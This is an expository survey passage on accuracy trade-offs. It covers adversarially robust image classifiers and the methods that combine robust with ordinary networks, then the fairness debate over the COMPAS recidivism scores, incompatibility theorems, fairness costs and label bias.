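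Later work has questioned the explanation more than the finding. In *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that the benefit comes from regularization, meaning any restriction on how complicated a function a network can learn. Adversarial training can impose such a restriction, but so can limiting the size of the network's weights. They argued that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for the benefit. In their simplest example, natural inputs lie on a thin surface in the space of possible inputs, and attacks push them off it. A model that fails badly off the surface is not robust, but it can still work well on the natural inputs of both the old task and the new one.

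In experiments on transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-10 to images of house numbers, Xu and colleagues found cases where more robust networks transferred worse, so a developer can't count on robustness to improve transfer. Their theorem is weaker evidence because it limits the difference between a model's loss on the new task and its loss on the old one, and a model can also reduce that difference by getting worse at the old task.

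Robustness often disappears during transfer, too. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Yamada and Otani, 2022) found that networks made robust on ImageNet did not stay robust after full retraining on CIFAR-10. A developer who wants a robust model for the new task has to train for robustness again, and starting from a robust network helps. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) concludes that robust pretraining is necessary for this. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), the four top-ranked networks after brief robust retraining had all started from robust ImageNet training.

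### Combining a robust network with an ordinary one

AdvProp discards the components that handle attacked images. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, instead kept two complete networks, an ordinary one, g, and a robust one, h. For each class i, the combined classifier takes a weighted average of the probabilities that the two networks assign:

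$$p_i(x)=(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x)+\alpha\,h_i(x)$$

The robust network's weight, α, must be at least ½. Otherwise an attacker who drives the ordinary network to full confidence in a wrong answer can always override the robust network.

Suppose that α is 0.6 and the photograph shows a cat. Without an attack, the ordinary network gives "cat" 100%, while the robust network gives "dog" 60% and "cat" 30%. The combined probabilities are 58% for "cat" and 36% for "dog", so the ordinary network's output corrects the robust network's mistake. Under an attack, the ordinary network gives "dog" 100%, but the robust network still gives "cat" 85% and "dog" 10%. The combination gives "cat" 51% and "dog" 46%, which is still right. If the attack had changed the robust network's probabilities to 70% for "cat" and 20% for "dog", the combination would have chosen "dog", although the robust network alone would have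 been right.

The method therefore depends on how confident the robust network is. Bai and colleagues proved that an attack cannot change the combined answer if the robust network's lead, the gap between its top two probabilities, stays at or above (1 − α)/α for every allowed change to the input. In the example, the required lead is 67 percentage points. Robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right about an attacked input than when they are wrong about an unaltered one, as the method requires. One that Bai and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had an average lead of 77 points when it was right under AutoAttack and 43 points when it was wrong about an unaltered photograph. The ordinary network's average lead was slightly larger when an attack had misled it (99 points) than when it was right about an unaltered photograph (98 points).

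### Adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS

Adaptive smoothing replaces the fixed α with one that a third network sets for each photograph, based on the internal features of the other two networks. Bai and colleagues trained this third network on ordinary and attacked photographs while leaving the other two unchanged. An attacker may try to fool the third network as well, so they added an attack designed to lower α to AutoAttack. In one test, this addition reduced robust accuracy from 42.78% to 42.66%.

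The robust component in that test was the 2019 TRADES network of Zhang and colleagues. Compared with that network alone, the combination raised standard accuracy by 6.6 points, to 91.51%, but lowered robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack, by 10.3 points.

Bai and colleagues also proved that an ideal rule for choosing α would lose nothing on either measure if no altered image lies within the attack size of images from two different classes. But the rule in their proof relies on the ordinary network exactly when its answer is correct, which requires already knowing the label. The theorem therefore gives little indication of what a trained network can achieve.

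*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) dropped the third network and strengthened the useful pattern of confidence directly. The method uses the ordinary network's chosen class but ignores its confidence. It transforms the robust network's outputs with a formula with three adjustable numbers, which makes confident answers more confident and brings classes with close scores nearer to a tie. In the CIFAR-10 model, α is about 0.999, so the ordinary network can change the answer only when the robust network's top two classes are almost exactly tied. A search chooses the three numbers and α to correct as many mistakes as possible while keeping about 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack. Neither network needs further training.

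| Images | Model | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust network of Wang, Pang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% | 78 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same, with adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 117 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust network of Peng and colleagues | 93.27% | 71.07% | 121 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same, with MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 151 |
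| CIFAR-100 | Robust network of Wang, Pang and colleagues | 75.22% | 42.67% | 78 |
| CIFAR-100 | The same, with adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% | 117 |
| CIFAR-100 | The same, with MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% | 108 |
| ImageNet | Robust transformer | 78.92% | 59.56% | 68 |
| ImageNet | The same, with MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% | 137 |

MixedNUTS gave the best trade-off on CIFAR-100, gaining 7.9 points of standard accuracy and losing 0.9 points of robust accuracy. It has to run both networks, which increased computation by 25% on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network is comparatively small, and doubled it on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the combination is still 3.3 points less accurate than the ordinary network alone, which reaches 98.50%.

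The developers measured the robust accuracies using attacks they had adapted to their own defence. MixedNUTS, like MeanSparse, hinders the calculations that most attacks rely on, so Bai and colleagues gave the attacks a smooth substitute. On CIFAR-100, a version of the attack that bypassed the transformation of the robust network's outputs lowered robust accuracy from 42.97% to 41.80%.

### How much of the loss came from sharing

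Some of the large gains in the table come from extra data rather than from separating the two goals, because the ordinary networks were trained on much larger image collections. Both papers also ran a fairer test that combined two networks of the same design, one trained in the ordinary way and one with TRADES at β = 6. Adjusting the weight given to each network produced better combinations of standard and robust accuracy than training single networks with intermediate values of β. A single TRADES network as large as the pair did no better than the smaller one, though Bai and colleagues thought its training settings probably didn't suit its size.

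The separation may matter most during training. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network, one on ordinary photographs and one on attacked ones. They kept a running average of the copies' parameters and, later in training, periodically reset both copies to it. The finished model is this average, so it handles both kinds of photograph with a single set of parameters and takes no more computation to run than an ordinary network of the same design. They report a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than earlier methods that train one network for both.

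Better single networks have also overtaken the combinations. On CIFAR-10, the 2025 transformer of Wu and colleagues is more accurate than MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing on both ordinary and attacked photographs. On CIFAR-100, it is 0.6 points less accurate than MixedNUTS on ordinary photographs but 2.3 points more accurate under AutoAttack. This fits the AdvProp results, where separate layers mattered much more for ResNets than for EfficientNet-B7. Some of the conflict between accuracy and robustness came from processing ordinary and attacked inputs with the same components. Developers can reduce it by using separate components or by building networks that handle both kinds of input well. Researchers have since applied separation to language models by confining safety updates to parts of the network.

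## Recidivism scores and what unequal base rates force

Researchers have claimed that a fair model, like a robust one, must be less accurate. The theorems on fairness apply more directly to real data than those on robustness, because many of them assume only that the groups have different base rates, which is easy to check. Much of this work responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend.

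### The dispute over COMPAS

The company Northpointe developed COMPAS, which scores each defendant from 1 to 10 using more than 100 factors, such as age and criminal history, but not race. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain people before trial. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and looked up who had reoffended within two years. It counted a new arrest as reoffending, although arrest records may misstate who offends.

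ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats every score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person will reoffend. Its counts give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |

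The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders COMPAS had flagged as higher risk. The false-negative rate is the share of reoffenders it had rated low risk. The predictive value is the share of flagged people who reoffended.

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe replied that a flag meant about the same in both groups, since 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. The scores were also roughly calibrated. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues reported in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) that among defendants who scored 7, 61% of black and 60% of white defendants reoffended.

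ProPublica's data set contained too many reoffenders because of a processing error. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), correcting the error lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates that ProPublica objected to.

### Why the false-positive rates differed

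*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that ProPublica's finding followed from the property that Northpointe cited in its defence. Suppose a tool rates two groups of 100 people each, with base rates of 50% and 30%, and has a predictive value of 60% and a false-negative rate of 40% in both groups.

In the first group, 50 people reoffend, and the tool flags 30 of them. These 30 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly. The other 50 people in the group do not reoffend, so the false-positive rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. In the second group, 30 people reoffend, and the tool flags 18 of them. These 18 are also 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 30 people, 12 of them wrongly. The other 70 people in this group do not reoffend, so the false-positive rate is 12 out of 70, or about 17%.

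The same steps give a general formula. If p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates, and PPV is the predictive value, then

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

In the example, the second and third factors are the same for both groups. The first factor is 1 for the group with a base rate of 50% and about 0.43 for the group with a base rate of 30%, so the false-positive rates have to differ. The tool's developers could equalise the false-positive rates only by making one of the other rates unequal. The table shows three options, with the first group's rate before the second's.

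| Rates the developers equalise | Predictive value | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value and false negatives | 60% / 60% | 40% / 40% | 40% / 17% |
| Predictive value and false positives | 60% / 60% | 74% / 40% | 17% / 17% |
| False positives and false negatives | 60% / 39% | 40% / 40% | 40% / 40% |

With the second option, the tool misses about three quarters of the reoffenders in the first group. With the third, a flagged person has a 60% chance of reoffending in one group and a 39% chance in the other. When base rates differ, a tool that wrongly flags anyone cannot make all three rates equal across the groups.

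In the COMPAS data, the first factor in the formula is 1.6 times as large for black defendants as for white ones. Even with the same predictive value and false-negative rate in both groups, COMPAS would have had a false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who reoffended. Some critics thought ProPublica should have counted only higher scores as predictions of reoffending, but Chouldechova found that the error rates remained clearly unequal with a higher cutoff.

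Unequal false-positive rates matter most when a flag leads to a harsher penalty. Suppose everyone rated low risk receives a one-month penalty and everyone flagged receives eleven months. Among defendants who would not reoffend, Chouldechova's formula for such policies gives the average difference between the groups as the ten-month difference in penalty multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, black defendants who would not reoffend would receive about two months more on average than their white counterparts.

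### The incompatibility theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. They considered three requirements:

- Scores are calibrated in each group.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

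They proved that a method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly. The theorem covers every way of producing scores, including human judgement.

The proof needs only two equations. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. For example, ten people with a score of 70% contribute a total of 7, and 7 of them reoffend. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. The last two requirements mean that x and y are the same in both groups, so in a group with base rate p,

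$$(1-p)\,x+p\,y=p$$

For base rates of 50% and 30%, this gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who will reoffend gets a score of 100% and everyone else gets 0%. If both groups had the same base rate, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions. Giving everyone the base rate as their score would then meet all three requirements, though such scores would be useless for telling people apart.

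Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. As the allowed deviations from the three requirements shrink towards zero, either the groups' base rates must become nearly equal or the predictions must become nearly perfect.

These theorems show that fairness requirements can conflict with one another, but not that a fair model must be less accurate than an unfair one. A perfectly accurate tool satisfies all the requirements, and greater accuracy usually reduces the conflict. If the tool in the example had a predictive value of 90% and a false-negative rate of 10%, the false-positive rates would be 10% and about 4%, a gap of 6 percentage points instead of 23.

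### What demographic parity costs

Demographic parity, or equal rates of positive predictions, does conflict with accuracy when base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under this requirement the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates:

$$\text{error}_1+\text{error}_2\ \ge\ |p_1-p_2|$$

To see why, suppose a tool flags 40 people in each group of 100. In the group where 50 reoffend, it must miss at least 10 of them. In the group where 30 reoffend, it must flag at least 10 people wrongly. The two error rates add up to at least 20%, the difference between the base rates. Flagging 50 people in each group could remove the errors in the first group but would cause at least 20 in the second. More data or a better algorithm cannot bring the total below 20%, because the limit applies even to someone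 who knows exactly who will reoffend.

At least one group therefore has an error rate of 10% or more, but the overall error rate can be much lower if that group is small. If the second group made up a tenth of the population and the tool made all its errors there, the overall error rate could be 2% even though a fifth of that group would receive wrong predictions.

By the same argument, each percentage point of difference allowed between the groups' rates of positive predictions lowers the minimum sum of their error rates by one point. If the rates may differ by 5 points, the error rates must still add up to at least 15%, and if they may differ by 20 points, the bound disappears.

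The bound sets a minimum for the total error, not for the error that parity adds. In ProPublica's data, the base rates differ by 12 points, so the two groups' error rates under any tool that satisfied parity would add up to at least 12%. Under COMPAS, they add up to 69%. The bound rules out a nearly perfect tool that satisfies parity, but it does not show that parity would make a tool as inaccurate as COMPAS less accurate.

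### What equalized odds costs

Equalized odds requires a predictor to have the same false-positive and true-positive rates in every group. This requirement doesn't reduce the accuracy of a perfect predictor, but it can reduce accuracy substantially when the available information does not allow good predictions.

*Consider the Alternatives* (Rothblum and Yona, 2021) gives an extreme example of this. Two groups of equal size have base rates of 80% and 20%, and the classifier knows only which group a person belongs to. The most accurate classifier predicts a positive outcome for everyone in the first group and a negative outcome for everyone in the second. It is right 80% of the time, but its false-positive rate is 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. To equalise the error rates, a classifier would have to ignore the group, which is its only information, and its accuracy would fall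 to 50%. By this report's definitions, the whole 30-point loss is intrinsic to the task. If the classifier also had features that revealed each person's outcome, the loss would be zero.

Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derived a limit that holds for every classifier. Let α be the overall share of positive outcomes. For each group, let d be the largest difference between the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate that any classifier could reach in that group. Then under exact equalized odds,

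$$\text{accuracy}\ \le\ \max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\min(\alpha,1-\alpha)\cdot\min(d_1,d_2)$$

The first term is the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome. The second is the most accuracy a classifier can add by using people's features. It depends on the smaller of the two d values because the classifier must have the same error rates in both groups, so the group where prediction is harder limits its performance in both.

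They estimated the limits for COMPAS, for the Adult census records, and for a data set of law students:

| Data set | No fairness requirement | Equalized odds within 5 points | Exact equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 80.1% | 72.3% | 69.5% |
| Law School | 81.4% | 74.3% | 72.4% |
| Adult | 91.4% | 90.9% | 89.0% |

The 80.1% and 69.5% figures are both upper limits, so the difference between them doesn't show that equalized odds reduces a real classifier's accuracy on COMPAS by 10.6 points. Real classifiers may fall further short of the first limit than of the second. COMPAS itself was right about 65% of the time in ProPublica's data, below both limits. Zhong and Tandon also had to estimate the d values with a trained model, which may underestimate them and make the limits too low.

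### Different thresholds for different groups

The bounds leave open how a developer should meet a fairness requirement with the least loss. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the best possible classifier when accuracy and fairness both count. Let η(x) be the probability that a person with features x has the outcome, and let η̄(x) be the probability that this person belongs to the group that currently receives more positive predictions. For demographic parity, the best classifier makes a positive prediction when

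$$\eta(x)\ >\ c+\lambda\,\big(\bar\eta(x)-\bar c\big)$$

Here c is the ordinary threshold, λ is the weight given to fairness, and c̄ is a reference value that determines whose threshold rises and whose falls.

Suppose a bank normally approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%, and so approves group A more often than group B. With λ = 0.2 and c̄ = 0.5, it would approve people in A only above 60% and people in B above 40%. If the bank does not record which group people belong to, but an applicant's other details indicate an 80% chance of belonging to A, the threshold for that applicant is 56%. The bank needs only two ordinary models, one to predict repayment and one to predict group membership, and can change λ without retraining either. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends such threshold corrections to several characteristics at once,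 such as race and sex.

The formula also shows why accuracy falls. An applicant from A with a 55% chance of repaying is now refused. Refusal is wrong 55% of the time and approval would have been wrong 45% of the time, so this change adds 0.1 expected errors. Refusing someone with a 90% chance of repaying would add 0.8. The best classifier changes the closest decisions first, so small improvements in fairness reduce accuracy only slightly and further ones reduce it more. Menon and Williamson proved that the loss grows in this way when fairness is measured by the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

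They also proved that some fairness can be required without reducing accuracy. The most accurate classifier already has a certain level of fairness, so a requirement at or below that level changes nothing. American employment guidelines contain an 80% rule for comparing the rates at which employers select members of different groups. If the most accurate classifier selects 50% of one group and 42% of another, the ratio is 84%, so it meets the rule with no loss of accuracy. More fairness can be required without reducing accuracy when the features that predict the outcome reveal little about group membership.

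Menon and Williamson stressed that this trade-off comes from the problem, not the technique. That is true when the probabilities in the formula are known exactly. In practice, developers must estimate them from limited data, so the technique can make the trade-off worse.

### The estimates from Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured how much fairness requirements increase violent crime, rather than how much they reduce accuracy. They assumed that a court wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible but that each detention also has a downside. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk exceeds a single threshold. They proved that if the court must detain both groups at the same rate, or have the same false-positive rate in both, the best rule uses a different threshold for each group.

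To estimate the effect, they used ProPublica's records of 3,377 black and white defendants and trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. Each rule they compared detained 30% of defendants. The single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among defendants not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones. They then compared this rule with the best rule under each of three fairness requirements.

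| Requirement | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom the single threshold would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The percentages in the middle column are relative. If released defendants committed 100 violent crimes under the single threshold, they would commit about 109 under demographic parity. The number of detainees is fixed, so a fair rule must release a higher-risk person for every lower-risk person it detains.

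How much of this trade-off is unavoidable depends on the fairness requirement. Perfect predictions would give both groups a false-positive rate of zero, so better information about defendants could in principle remove the 7% increase. Equal detention rates would still conflict with the aim of detaining only people who would commit a violent crime, because the base rates differ. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) puts these rates at 21% for black defendants and 12% for white defendants in Broward County, again measured by arrests.

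The conflict can remain even when base rates are equal. Suppose everyone in one group has a 30% risk, while in another group half the people have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk, so the base rate is 30% in both. A court that detains everyone above a 40% risk would detain nobody in the first group and half of the second, including 36% of the people in the second group who would not have reoffended. Corbett-Davies and colleagues pointed out that such differences in the spread of risk usually lead to unequal detention and false-positive rates. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues allows all three of their requirements to hold when base rates are equal, but meeting them may require ignoring useful information about individuals.

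These results led some researchers to object to defining fairness as equal error rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that the thresholds needed to equalise error rates usually differ from the best threshold for any community. A court might have to detain low-risk people in one group and release high-risk people in the other, which could harm both groups.

Applying a single threshold to calibrated scores can also be unfair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagined white and black defendants who reoffend at the same rate, 20%. A malicious official ignores white defendants' criminal records and scores them all 20%, but uses black defendants' records to score them 10%, 20% or 40%. All these scores are calibrated, yet with a threshold of 30% the official releases every white defendant, however dangerous, and detains the black defendants who score 40%. Calibration was therefore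 not enough to show that COMPAS was fair, even though the company's critics had chosen a measure that COMPAS could not satisfy while staying calibrated.

### How far approximate fairness escapes the theorems

Few courts or banks need rates to be exactly equal. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argued that the incompatibility theorems matter much less in practice if small differences are acceptable. They calculated how many combinations of rates satisfy several requirements at once within a given tolerance.

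Their simplest formula covers false-positive rates, false-negative rates and overall accuracy. If each may differ between groups by at most γ, and the base rates differ by Δ, the share of all possible combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates that qualify is

$$\frac{4\gamma}{\Delta}-\frac{4\gamma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For base rates of 30% and 50% and a tolerance of 5 points, this is 75%. These three requirements can hold exactly even when base rates differ, so the result is less surprising than it looks. For example, a tool with false-positive and false-negative rates of 40% in both groups is 60% accurate in both, whatever their base rates. The dispute over COMPAS was about predictive value, which does depend on base rates.

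Bell and colleagues had no simple formula for requirements that include predictive value, so they used a computer to count the combinations of whole-percentage rates that met them. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many solutions when the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

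Even if the requirements have many solutions on paper, a particular tool may not achieve any of them. In the earlier example, the predictive value was 60%, the false-negative rate was 40%, and the false-positive rates were 40% and 17%. Suppose the developers may let predictive values and false-negative rates differ between the groups by 5 points. They would narrow the gap in false-positive rates most by giving the group with the higher base rate a predictive value of 62.5% and a false-negative rate of 42.5%, and the other group 57.5% and 37.5%. The false-positive rates would then be about 35% and 20%, still 15 points apart. With a tolerance of 10 points on every rate, the developers could satisfy all three requirements. With a tolerance of 5 points, they would need a more accurate tool or one that flags far fewer people. For instance, if the predictive value were 90% in both groups, the false-positive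 rates would be about 7% and 3%.

Bell and colleagues also looked for solutions in five real data sets. For each task, they asked whether a list of people could have nearly equal false-positive rates, false-negative rates and predictive values across groups without losing any predictive value, which they capped at 70%. The answer depended on how many people the list had to contain.

| Task | Base rates | Possible list sizes, as a share of all people |
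|---|---|---|
| Employment in New York | Women 44%, men 49% | Any |
| Ukrainian mathematics exam | Urban 28%, rural 40% | 5–90% |
| Travel time in New York | 49% to 69% in four racial groups | 5–55% |
| Diabetes risk in Bangladesh | Men 45%, women 90% | 5–10% |
| Ukrainian German-language exam | Urban 9%, rural 27% | None |

The gap in the mathematics exam is about as large as the one in the COMPAS data, and fair lists of almost any size were possible. But the program that made the lists used the true outcomes to choose whom to include, so Bell and colleagues showed that fair lists exist without showing that a model could find them from information available before the outcome.

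Dividing people into smaller groups also makes the requirements harder to satisfy. The largest difference in base rates among black women, black men, white women and white men is at least as large as the difference between black and white people overall, and usually larger.

### Limits in the data and faults in the model

Wang and colleagues distinguished "aleatoric discrimination", which comes from the data, from "epistemic discrimination", which comes from choices made in developing the model. These correspond to intrinsic cost and method cost. On COMPAS and Adult, the best methods' loss of accuracy under equalized odds was almost entirely intrinsic.

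The two problems need different remedies. Better records can reduce aleatoric discrimination. But if the model is too simple to describe one group, more records for that group will not help, and the developer needs a better model. Wang and colleagues cited a survey that counted nearly 400 methods for making classifiers fairer, and argued that testing more of them on the usual data sets would bring little benefit.

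Unequal error rates alone are not enough to determine which remedy is needed. Rothblum and Yona illustrated this with a linear classifier that is always right about one group and wrong about half of the other. In one version, a different line equalises the error rates and is more accurate overall, so the original classifier is needlessly unfair. In the other, no line separates the second group's positive and negative cases, and the only obvious way to equalise the error rates is to make many errors in the first group. They proposed rejecting a classifier when an available alternative is fairer and does not lose too much accuracy. Users must still decide how much loss is acceptable.

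### Which results still stand

All the theorems remain correct, but they support different conclusions about accuracy.

| Requirement | What it conflicts with | When the conflict disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration together with equal average scores for people with the same outcome | The requirements conflict with one another | Equal base rates or perfect prediction |
| Equal predictive values, false-positive rates and false-negative rates | The requirements conflict with one another | Equal base rates or no false positives |
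| Demographic parity | Accuracy | The most accurate classifier already selects both groups at the same rate |
| Equalized odds | Accuracy, when prediction is imperfect | The most accurate classifier already has equal error rates, as a perfect one does |

Calibration alone need not reduce accuracy. If a model's features include group membership, the true probabilities given those features are calibrated in every group and are also the best basis for accurate decisions.

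The case for an intrinsic loss of accuracy is strongest for demographic parity. When base rates differ between groups, a classifier that satisfies parity must make some errors, even if every person's outcome is known in advance. Requiring only approximate parity lowers this minimum error, which reaches zero once the allowed gap in positive prediction rates is as large as the difference in base rates.

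Under equalized odds, the intrinsic cost depends on what the records reveal about each person, and perfectly informative records would eliminate it.

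## When the labels used to measure accuracy are biased

Studies of the tradeoff between fairness and accuracy usually count a prediction as wrong when it disagrees with the recorded outcome. But records of arrests, loans or job performance can be unfair. Label bias means that recorded labels misstate the truth differently for different groups. A classifier that corrects for this bias is then marked wrong for correct predictions. The same happens to a robust image classifier when an attack changes what a photograph shows but the label still describes the original.

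Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on managers' reviews of past employees. Among 100 qualified members of group B, 80 did the job well, but prejudiced managers rated half of those 80 as failures. The reviews therefore show 40 successes and 60 failures. A model that rejects all 100 is 60% accurate when measured against the reviews, but only 20% accurate when measured against actual job performance. A model that accepts all 100 is 40% accurate on the first measure and 80% on the second. Ordinary training optimizes for agreement with the reviews, so it produces the model that rejects everyone in the group.

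### How a fairness requirement can correct the error

Equal opportunity is a weaker version of equalized odds that requires only equal true-positive rates, meaning that the model must accept the same share of the successful people in each group. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 qualified and 100 unqualified people, and in each group 80 of the qualified and 20 of the unqualified would succeed. The managers rate everyone in A correctly but record half of B's successes as failures.

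| Model | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the qualified in A and nobody in B | 77.5% | 65% |
| Accepts the qualified in both groups | 72.5% | 80% |
| Accepts nobody | 62.5% | 50% |

Without a fairness requirement, training picks the first model, which violates equal opportunity because it accepts 80% of the recorded successes in A and none in B. The second model satisfies the requirement even on the biased records, accepting 80 of A's 100 recorded successes and 40 of B's 50. To meet the requirement, a model that rejected everyone in B would also have to reject everyone in A, which would lower its recorded accuracy to 62.5%. Requiring equal opportunity therefore leads to the second model, which lowers measured accuracy by 5 points but raises true accuracy by 15.

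Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved when this works. Let r be B's share of the population, η the share of people whose outcome does not match their qualifications (0.2 in the example), and ν the share of B's successes recorded as failures (0.5 in the example). Equal opportunity then recovers the Bayes-optimal classifier if

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu)-\eta\big]>0$$

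The first term reflects the recorded accuracy that a model would lose by rejecting the qualified people in A. The second reflects the same loss for B, and it is negative when rejecting the qualified people in B would raise recorded accuracy. In the example, the condition holds as long as B makes up less than three quarters of the population.

Blum and Stangl also studied data missing some of B's successes or failures. Equal opportunity recovers the best classifier, however strong either bias is, if B makes up at most a third of the population, η is below a quarter, and some correctly labelled successes remain. They compared equal opportunity with equalized odds and with reweighting, which counts B's recorded successes more heavily until successes have the same weight in both groups.

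| Method | Some of B's successes missing | Some of B's successes recorded as failures | Both kinds of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers, under a condition | Recovers, under a condition | Recovers, under two conditions |
| Equalized odds | Recovers, under a condition | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers | Recovers | Can fail |

Equalized odds fails when successes are mislabelled as failures, because even the best classifier then has unequal false-positive rates when measured against the recorded labels. In the example, the best classifier accepts 20 of group A's 100 recorded failures (20%) and 60 of group B's 150 (40%), although 40 of those 60 people actually succeeded.

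Reweighting can fail when two biases offset each other in the success rate. Suppose that 30 of 120 people in B succeed, that managers record 15 of these successes as failures, and that 60 of the 90 real failures are missing from the data. The records then contain 15 successes and 45 failures. Successes make up 25% of both the records and the population, so reweighting changes nothing, even though the records list half of the real successes as failures.

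Demographic parity, which requires a model to accept equal shares of each group, fails when successes are missing from the records. Suppose that half of each group is qualified, that all qualified people succeed and nobody else does, and that half of B's successes are missing. Qualified people then make up half of A's records but only a third of B's, so a model that accepts equal shares has to make mistakes. Blum and Stangl wrote that demographic parity is also inadequate when successes are mislabelled. But it works in the hiring example, because the best model accepts half of each group whatever the managers write in their reviews.

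These proofs assume unlimited data, accurate records for group A, and mislabelling that affects B's successes at random. They also assume that the groups' true base rates are equal, which removes the main source of conflict between fairness and accuracy. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) extended the result to any data distribution and any class of models, but only where the most accurate classifier in the class is already fair and meets a further robustness condition.

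### Simulations in which the true labels are known

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested the idea on data for which they had both true and biased labels. They generated some of the data themselves. For the rest, they took the COMPAS records, treated recorded reoffending as the truth, and simulated biased labels. In one version they also removed records until the groups had equal base rates. They then trained ordinary models and models with a penalty for violating demographic parity.

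When the groups had equal base rates, the fairer models were often less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the true ones, and this advantage grew with the amount of bias. With the original, unequal COMPAS base rates, fairness lowered accuracy even on the true labels when the label bias was weak, and raised it only after Wick and colleagues made the bias strong enough to outweigh the real difference between the groups.

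They also made successes from the disadvantaged group less likely to appear in the training data. Two standard fairness methods then overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Mislabelling leaves the mix of people in the data unchanged, so a model that is fair on the data is also fair in the population. But when people are missing from the data, the mix changes and even a perfectly fair model can show a gap between the groups, so a method that forces this gap to zero overcorrects.

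Wick and colleagues avoided the overcorrection by measuring the gap on a separate set of unlabelled people whom the selection had not affected. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), one reviewer called it a critical limitation to assume that such unlabelled data are fair. Wick and colleagues conceded that their general idea "appears to beg the question", because they assume that the truth is fair and then find that fairness improves accuracy. But they argued that the improvement is still not guaranteed, since a model that guesses at random is also fair.

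### Ideal distributions and additional features

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assumed that the labels are right and the features are biased. In their example, an exam is used to predict success, and half of each group would succeed. People who would succeed score 4 on average in both groups, while those who would fail average 0 in group A and 1 in group B. The standard deviation is 1 in each case, so the exam separates those who would succeed from those who would fail less clearly in group B.

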